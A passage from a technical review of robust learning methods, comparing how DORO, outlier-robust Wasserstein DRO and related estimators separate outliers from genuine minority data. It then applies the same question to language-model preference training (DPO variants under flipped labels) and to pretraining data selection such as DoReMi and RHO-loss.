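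At ε = 0.005, the filter discards 814 of the 162,770 training images. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, so the filter would remove 59 percent of the group if every discarded image showed a blond man. At ε = 0.01, it could remove the whole group. Performance may therefore have declined above 0.005 because the filter had no errors left to remove, because it had started to remove rare genuine examples, or both. The improvement up to 0.005 suggests that the filter did not mainly remove useful members of the worst group, but the study did not report which images it dropped.

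The best α is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Protecting blond men with CVaR would require α of about 0.0085, but in a test of several values with ε = 0.01, both versions of DORO did best at α = 0.25. At that value, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the data, so it does not explain why DORO helped small groups in the CelebA experiments.

### Replacing a fraction of the data for free

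Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, start from an adversary who moves points instead of reweighting them. They modify the Wasserstein distance so that one may replace a fraction ε of one distribution before measuring how far the mass must travel. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within ρ of the training data under this distance.

Suppose the 50 among the ten recovery times is a typing error for 10, and patients in a new town take one day longer to recover than those in the sample. If ε = 0.1, replacing the 50 with a 10 does not count toward ρ. Adding a day to every value moves the values by one day on average, so the ambiguity set contains the true future distribution when ρ = 1. More generally, the set contains it if the contamination is within ε and the shift is within ρ.

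The set also contains distributions in which the 50 is genuine and one of the tens has become 365. Li and colleagues prove that when ρ = 0, the worst-case loss is

(1 − ε) · (CVaR at level 1 − ε) + ε · (largest possible loss).

The adversary drops the best-fitted fraction ε and puts that mass on the worst possible value, which is the opposite of trimming.

Nietert et al. make the problem tractable by restricting the adversary in two ways. The free step may only delete training data, and the final distribution's mean squared distance from a chosen centre must be at most σ². The second restriction is a structural assumption that can suppress outliers.

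Suppose the hospital chooses a centre of 10 days and σ = 3, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0. A weight of w on the 50-day value adds 1,600w to the mean squared distance from the centre, which may not exceed σ² = 9. The adversary can therefore give that value only about 0.5 percent of the weight, and the estimate is 10.2 days. With σ = 15, the restriction has no effect and the value gets 11 percent of the weight. The estimate is then 14.2 days, the same as for CVaR with α = 0.9.

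Li and colleagues criticise this approach as a defence against corrupted training data for three reasons. First, its error bounds grow with the number of measurements per record. Second, if moves are penalised in proportion to their distance, the worst-case squared loss is infinite for every θ, so the method cannot estimate a mean with squared loss. Other methods can do so with an error of order σ√ε + ρ under the same combination of small shifts and gross errors. Third, when there is no shift, the method reduces to a form of CVaR, which is sensitive to outliers.

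The second and third criticisms apply fully to the original definition. Li and colleagues derive the CVaR limit for the restricted version by letting σ go to infinity. A tight, correct bound avoids that limit, as the 10.2-day estimate shows.

In high dimensions, even a tight bound may not exclude bad records, because it limits the total squared distance over all measurements. In the earlier attack on 100 measurements, the bad records are no further from the centre than typical clean ones, so a bound that includes the clean data also includes the bad records.

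Wang, Shen and co-authors (2024) also build outlier resistance into the ambiguity set, using a transport distance that does not require the two distributions to match completely. They subtract a penalty based on prior knowledge of which points are suspicious. Li and colleagues note that the experiments of Wang, Shen and co-authors showed better resistance to outliers than the method of Nietert and co-authors, but that they proved no explicit bound on the error.

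### Treating contamination and shift separately

Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any combined method. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no distribution shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. The original definition by Nietert and co-authors fails the first check.

To account for both contamination and distribution shift, Li and colleagues centre the Wasserstein ball on the clean distribution P₀ instead of the contaminated training data. In their model, an adversary replaces a fraction ε of a clean sample, and the future distribution may lie up to a Wasserstein distance ρ from P₀. The analyst never observes P₀, so the method must solve the problem without knowing it.

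The solution works for models that predict from a weighted sum θ · x of the inputs, with a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ. Moving an input by a distance t changes θ · x by at most t‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, and so changes the loss by at most ζt‖θ‖. If inputs move by ρ on average and labels stay fixed, the expected loss rises by at most ρζ‖θ‖. For absolute, Huber, hinge and logistic loss, the adversary can reach this limit, so the worst-case loss is

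(average loss on clean data) + ρζ‖θ‖.

For example, the second term is 2.5 when ρ = 0.5, ζ = 1 and θ = (3, 4). This term does not depend on the data, so outliers can affect only the first term.

The algorithm minimizes the sum using robust mean estimation. For each example i, it keeps a number sᵢ that approximates the slope of the example's loss at the current prediction. In each round, it does the following:

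1. Estimate the mean of sᵢxᵢ over the clean examples with the filter.
2. Use this mean and the penalty ρζ‖θ‖ to update θ.
3. Update every sᵢ separately, using the new θ and the raw data.

A corrupted example can distort only its own sᵢ in step 3, so the fraction of bad terms stays small, and the filter handles them in the next round. Li and colleagues prove that multiplying the points of a stable set by bounded numbers leaves the set stable enough for the filter, even though the numbers depend on earlier rounds. The number of rounds is of order 1/√ε.

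If the inputs have variance at most σ² in every direction, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order σζ‖θ*‖√ε, where θ* is the best parameter. Cutting contamination from 4 to 1 percent halves this bound. For d-dimensional inputs and a fixed limit on the length of θ, the required sample size is of order d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The result requires no assumption about the labels, so it still holds if an adversary corrupts them as well.

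Li and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first efficient one with a rigorous guarantee against both outliers and distribution shift. They have not tested it on data, and it does not cover neural networks or squared loss.

The method also avoids much of the conflict over high-loss points, because it protects against shift by penalizing large parameters and never upweights a badly fitted group. A change in the mix of patients can require a very large ρ. If the share of slow patients rises from 10 to 50 percent, 40 percent of the recovery times increase by 40 days, so the Wasserstein distance is 16 days. The filter may also remove genuine members of a small group. The variance assumption limits how much this can worsen the overall objective, but not how much it can harm that group.

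### Where DORO's filter fails

Li and colleagues also show that DORO can fail at estimating a mean. They use squared loss and CVaR with α = 1, so there is no shift and DORO only trims the highest losses. Their example is the earlier attack with d measurements instead of 100 and the bad records √d from the centre.

Like best-case reweighting, DORO drops clean records, and its estimate moves closer to the outliers. The error is at least of order ε√d, which is about 10 units when ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000 measurements.

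Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the heuristic algorithm, which has no proof of convergence. But an exact minimizer would also fail, because dropping clean records minimizes the trimmed loss here.

The failure is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theorem, whose bound on the excess loss is proportional to the root-mean-square loss. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the root-mean-square loss is about 101, because the loss sums the squared errors of all the measurements. The bound is then about 67, while the actual excess is little more than 1. An assumption about losses can be much weaker than the usual assumption about data, even when both seem mild.

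The theorem is also weak when there are few measurements. For squared loss, the excess loss equals the squared error of the mean, so an excess loss of order √ε means an error of order ε^(1/4). The theorem assumes that the loss has a bounded second moment, which amounts to a bounded fourth moment of the data. Under that assumption, robust mean estimation achieves an error of order ε^(3/4). At ε = 0.01, these powers are 0.32 and 0.03, a tenfold difference.

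### Comparing distributions by their losses

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the ambiguity set through the loss function itself. A distribution Q belongs to the set if, for every allowed θ,

(expected loss under Q) ≤ (reference estimate of the expected loss) + ρ,

and if its mean squared size is at most a chosen limit. This ignores differences that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the hospital quotes a recovery time and a cost, and adds up the absolute errors of the two. Whether slow patients are also expensive patients has no effect on the expected loss of any pair of quotes, although it can change the Wasserstein distance a great deal.

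With clean data, the reference estimate is the average loss on the sample. For corrupted data, Fang and colleagues use a median-of-means estimate, which divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. One bad value can therefore distort only one block's average. If the ten recovery times are paired in increasing order, the pairs average 8.5, 9.5, 10, 11 and 31 days, so the estimate is 10 days.

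The analyst needs more than twice as many blocks as bad points to be safe wherever the bad points fall. With ε = 0.01, each block must then have fewer than 50 records. If genuine slow patients make up 1 percent of the data, about 61 percent of random blocks of 49 contain none of them, so the group has little effect on the median. Like trimming, median-of-means can therefore suppress a minority about as small as the contaminated fraction.

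The main advantage of this ambiguity set is that its radius can shrink faster with sample size when the data have many dimensions. In the standard analysis, a Wasserstein ball that covers the true distribution has a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/d) for d > 2 measurements. With ten measurements, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. Fang and colleagues show that, if the reference estimate is accurate enough for each fixed θ, their radius can shrink like n^(−1/2) apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The radius still depends on the number of components of θ, which in a linear model grows with the number of inputs.

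This guarantee applies to performance on the distribution that produced the clean data. The ball accounts for sampling error and shrinks to nothing as the sample grows, so its protection against a change in the population fades too. The method is also limited to piecewise linear losses, such as absolute or hinge loss.

### What separates an outlier from a minority

The table lists what each method assumes about clean data or errors.

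| Method | What it guards against besides outliers | Assumption that separates outliers from genuine data |
|---|---|---|
| DORO | Poor service to unknown groups | Errors have the highest losses, and ε is well below the group's share α |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, restricted version | Moderate movement of the data | Clean data have a known limit on their mean squared distance from a known centre |
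| Wang and co-authors | Moderate movement of the data | Prior knowledge identifies suspicious points |
| Li and colleagues | Moderate movement of the inputs | Clean inputs have limited variance in every direction |
| Fang and colleagues, with median-of-means | Sampling error | Errors affect fewer than half of the blocks |

Of these methods, only DORO deliberately upweights badly served groups. When errors and genuine records look the same, it can separate them only by how many there are. Suppose 980 of 1,000 records show 10 days and 20 show 50 days. With ε = α = 0.01, DORO drops ten of the 20 and estimates 30 days. If only ten records show 50 days, it drops them all and estimates 10 days, even if all ten belong to real patients.

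## Suppression and upweighting in the training of language models

A language model usually learns first to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, which is called pretraining, and later from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Both kinds of data contain errors and rare material that the model should learn. Li and colleagues list pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment with human preferences among the uses of DRO. However, some of the methods called DRO lower the weight of high-loss points instead of raising it.

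### Learning from pairs of answers

In preference data, each prompt comes with two answers and a label for the one that a rater preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model in training, π, with a fixed reference model, π₀, which is usually the same model before this stage. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, the margin of the pair is

m = b · [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))],

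where b is a positive constant. The model's probability for the recorded label is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the loss is −log p. Its slope shows that each pair pulls its own margin upwards with strength 1 − p. This pull never exceeds 1, so DPO, like Huber's estimator, limits the influence of a badly fitted pair without removing it.

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so every pair has p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A pair gets a high loss only if training on other pairs moves the model toward the opposite preference. This can happen because a tired rater clicked the wrong answer, or because the rater belongs to a minority with different views.

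Suppose that 90 percent of the labels for a question favour answer A and 10 percent favour B, and that the model can freely set a, its probability that A is preferred. The gradients from the two groups of labels cancel when 0.9 · (1 − a) = 0.1 · a, so direct preference optimization (DPO) gives a = 0.9. The pairs that favour B then have a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for the others. If the B labels are mistakes, a should be 1. If a tenth of raters really prefer B, 0.9 describes the raters correctly, but a developer who expects more users to prefer B may want a lower value.

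### Which way each formula moves a high-loss pair

Noise-corrected losses start from an assumed flip rate ε, the share of labels that are reversed. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss and ℓ(−m) for the loss with the label reversed. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives the loss for conservative DPO (cDPO) as

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m),

and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for robust DPO (rDPO) as

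[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the expected rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Differentiating the losses shows that cDPO subtracts ε from the DPO gradient weight of every pair, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, each pair's weight falls by 0.1 under cDPO and rises by 0.125 under rDPO, whatever the pair's loss.

In the example, cDPO lowers a to 0.82 because it treats every label as slightly doubtful, while rDPO raises a to 1 because it assumes that a tenth of the labels are flipped and undoes that many. With ε = 0.05, rDPO would raise a to 0.94.

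*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO). The method picks the distribution in a KL ball around the data that maximizes the expected value of log p, and therefore minimizes the expected loss ℓ = −log p. Each pair's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ), or p^(1/τ), where the temperature τ sets how uneven the weights are. Dr. DPO is the tilted loss with a negative tilt, so it suppresses high-loss pairs.

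Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let the adversary maximize the loss instead. Their Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), as in ordinary KL-based DRO. Wu and colleagues illustrate Dr. DPO with two preference pairs, one with a loss of 0.1 and one with a flipped label and a loss of 1.0. With τ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives 99.99 percent of the weight to the low-loss pair, while KLDPO would give the same share to the flipped pair.

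Wu and colleagues call their weights a worst-case distribution. They prove that the loss on an ideal distribution, which ranks the answers correctly, is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that approaches zero as the sample grows. This bound cannot hold for every distribution in the ball, because the ball includes the unweighted data, whose average loss in the two-pair example is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

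Later papers differ in how they classify the method. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) groups it with methods that guard against changes in the data distribution, while *PORT* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the influence of corrupted pairs. The weight formula supports the second description.

An adversary can also be limited to changing labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for this limit on the grounds that developers control the prompts and answers, whereas more data would not settle what people prefer. Jian and Yang (2026) include such an adversary in a larger method, *TPO*. If the adversary may reverse a share ρ of each label, it does so only when this raises the loss, that is, for pairs with a positive margin m. The worst-case loss is then ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0). The added term penalizes confidence in pairs that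 the model already fits and leaves the gradients of high-loss pairs unchanged, so the relative influence of high-loss pairs grows.

Xu and colleagues' second method, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), penalizes how sharply the loss changes with small changes in the input. If the margin's sensitivity to the input is held fixed, the penalty adds a gradient on the margin proportional to p(1 − p)². This is largest at p = 1/3 and close to zero for pairs that the model fits very badly, so WDPO treats the most extreme pairs much as DPO does.

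In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) sought a redescending loss, whose pull returns to zero for very badly fitted pairs. In their Hölder-DPO, a flipped pair's influence is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p), with k = 2 by default. They state that no earlier method is redescending and that a flipped pair's influence under Dr. DPO approaches a non-zero constant. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' formula for Dr. DPO, which gives a pull proportional to p^(1/τ) · (1 − p). With τ = 0.5, this is the same expression as Hölder-DPO's default. The claim about Dr. DPO would be right for a data set with a single pair, where Dr. DPO reduces to DPO because there is nothing to reweight.

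The next table compares the pull of two pairs, one with p = 0.01 and one with p = 0.7. The last column gives a, the probability for A in the 90 and 10 percent example.

| Method | Pull, up to a constant | Badly fitted pair relative to well-fitted pair | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | (1 − p)/p | 231 | 0.75 |
| Label adversary, ρ = 0.1 | 1 − p, less 0.1 if p > 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
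| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 − p | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 1 − p | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.125 − p | 2.6 | 1 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, k = 2 | p²(1 − p) | 0.0007 | 1 |

Dr. DPO's default setting, τ = 1, therefore makes the model certain of the majority's answer, even if every dissenting label reflects the annotator's real preference.

### Tests with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels, after randomly reversing some of the labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer higher. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer.

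| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate, no added flips | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level. The win rates are harder to interpret, because when 40 percent of the labels were wrong, Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points while its accuracy fell by seven.

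Dr. DPO also did better when no labels were deliberately flipped, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels contain errors. Sincere minority views could produce the same result, because a model that ignores them may agree more often with the typical test label.

As with image labels, random flips are an easy case for suppression. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) added a harder test that reversed labels to make shorter answers seem better. Its method lowers the weight of pairs with fragile margins, which a small change in the model could upset. The method beat other noise-resistant methods on both kinds of flips.

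Fujisawa and colleagues compared four methods on multilingual conversations with 40 percent of the labels flipped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 58.0 percent for DPO, 57.4 for rDPO, 60.6 for Dr. DPO and 63.1 for Hölder-DPO.

They also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong and flag the pairs with the lowest p as likely errors. This assumes that, for clean data, a model with the right parameters would give a flipped label a probability near zero. The assumption fails for close calls. If 60 percent of raters would choose the first answer, even a perfect model gives the reverse label a probability of 0.4. In one of their tests, on film reviews, they kept only pairs whose scores from an automatic rater differed by more than 0.1, which removed the closest calls.

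When 40 percent of the pairs in that test were flipped, the estimated error rate ranged from 24 percent at k = 2 to 44 percent at k = 8. At k = 2, 93 percent of the pairs that the method flagged had been flipped, compared with 79 percent at k = 8.

Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 percent of the original Anthropic HH labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate of every method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of the removed pairs and found many in which both answers gave the information that a harmful request asked for, and the rankings of these pairs were inconsistent. Such pairs may have no right label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) likewise argues that robust preference methods mostly treat a pair as either correct or flipped, even when it gives little information about preferences. Because GPT-4 judged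 the results, the higher win rates do not show whether the removed labels were errors or opinions that differ from GPT-4's.

### Tests with changed preferences and groups of raters

Xu and colleagues tested how KLDPO and WDPO handle a change in preferences. They trained a small model on artificial preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then scored it on mixtures of preferences that increasingly favoured anger. DPO did best when the mixture matched the training data, but its scores fell sharply as the mixture changed. The scores of KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly stable.

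In a larger test, an automatic reward model scored ten answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained on the best and worst. With an 8-billion-parameter model and τ = 0.01, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on following instructions (0.75 versus 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 versus 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44). These tests measure ability, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well KLDPO handles changes in what people want.

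At τ = 0.01, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. That would be dangerous with human labels, because a single misclick could dominate a training step. Here a reward model supplied the labels, and a pair made from the best and worst of ten answers is unlikely to be reversed. Wu and colleagues flipped labels but kept preferences fixed, while Xu and colleagues' main experiments changed preferences without flipping labels, so each method was tested under conditions that suited it.

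The guarantees for KLDPO and WDPO also require more data. With n samples, Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in the fitted parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data rather than four times as much. They leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, a method can upweight a group without upweighting every high-loss pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts group DRO to preference data. Group DRO reweights only whole groups, so a misclick gains weight only if the model also fits the rest of its group badly.

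Tests of the method used survey questions about politics, religion and other topics, with between 309 and 712 questions each for Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most common one, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the other options. The method gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. It raised accuracy for the country where it was lowest and narrowed the gap in loss between countries.

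These gains do not extend to minorities within a country, because the training pairs contained only each country's most common answer. Ramesh and colleagues also put the country's name in the prompt, so the model could learn a different answer for each country. Without the name, if two groups disagreed about A and B, the model would have to compromise between them, and the worst-group loss would be lowest at a = 0.5, whatever the groups' sizes. Adding the name avoids this compromise, but the prompt then has to identify the user's group whenever the model is used.

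In simulations with two groups, giving each group equal total weight helped when the groups differed in size, but not when they were the same size and one was harder to learn. The group robust method helped in both cases, though Ramesh and colleagues say it offers little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult.

Jian and Yang's method combines several adversaries, each with its own radius. One changes the proportions of the groups, another alters the prompts within a group, and a third reverses labels. This makes the developer's assumptions explicit, because the radius for label errors can be set separately from the radius for new users. However, the developer has to choose more radii, and the error bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the smallest group's size.

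### Loss in excess of a reference model

In pretraining there are no labels to distrust, but some text is garbled or impossible to predict. *DomainPilot* (2026) warns that the loss on a piece of text mixes up at least four things: novelty, noise, the difficulty of the subject and the instability of short texts. One remedy is to subtract the loss of a reference model:

excess loss = (loss of the model in training) − (loss of the reference model).

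Suppose a string of random characters has a loss of 8 under both the model in training and the reference model. Its excess loss is zero, so it gets little weight. A chemistry passage with a loss of 4 under the model in training and 2 under the reference model has an excess loss of 2, which suggests there is something left to learn. Ranking by raw loss would instead put the random characters first.

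DoReMi, a method from 2023, uses excess loss to decide how much text to take from each domain, such as books or computer code. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) and *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. Train a reference model on an initial mixture of domains.
2. Train a second model, the proxy, with group DRO, raising the weight of domains where its excess loss is high.
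3. Average each domain's weight over the whole of this training run.
4. Train the final model on the resulting mixture.

RHO-loss (2022) applies the idea to single examples. Its reference model is trained on held-out data, and the main model trains only on the examples in each large batch with the highest excess loss. Rho-1 (2024) applies it to tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model predicts, so training can skip a garbled phrase and still use the rest of the document.

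All three methods upweight text that has high loss under the model in training but not under the reference model, and suppress text that has high loss under both. The reference model therefore has the same role as a structural assumption in robust statistics, because it determines which high-loss text counts as noise. The methods will treat a rare dialect as noise if the reference model was never trained on it, and they will treat text that repeats a systematic error as worth learning if the reference model has learned that error.

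DoReMi subtracts a reference model's loss from the proxy model's loss in each domain. The subtracted loss resembles the calibration constants of Słowik and Bottou, who suggested using the lowest loss that a model can reach on each group alone. But the reference model learns from the initial mixture, so it may be poor at domains that are rare there. Suppose the best achievable loss in a rare domain is 2.0, the reference model's loss is 3.0 and the proxy's is 3.1. The excess loss is 0.1, although training could lower the proxy's loss by 1.1. A common domain with a reference loss of 2.5 and a proxy loss of 2.8 has an excess loss of 0.3, so it would get more weight, even if the reference model is already as good there as a model can be.

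Later tests of these methods have been less favourable than the original papers. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with a fixed computing budget. They found that the advantage of RHO-loss disappeared when the step size in the ordinary training used for comparison was fully reduced by the end of the budget. In *Aioli* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that no existing method for choosing domain weights, including DoReMi, consistently beat taking equal amounts from every domain.

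The results also depend on how developers divide the text into domains. *Data Mixing Agent* notes that most methods divide it by source, and that recent work has stressed defining domains more carefully. If a domain contains both garbled pages and rare but valuable ones, DoReMi has to raise or lower the weight of both together.
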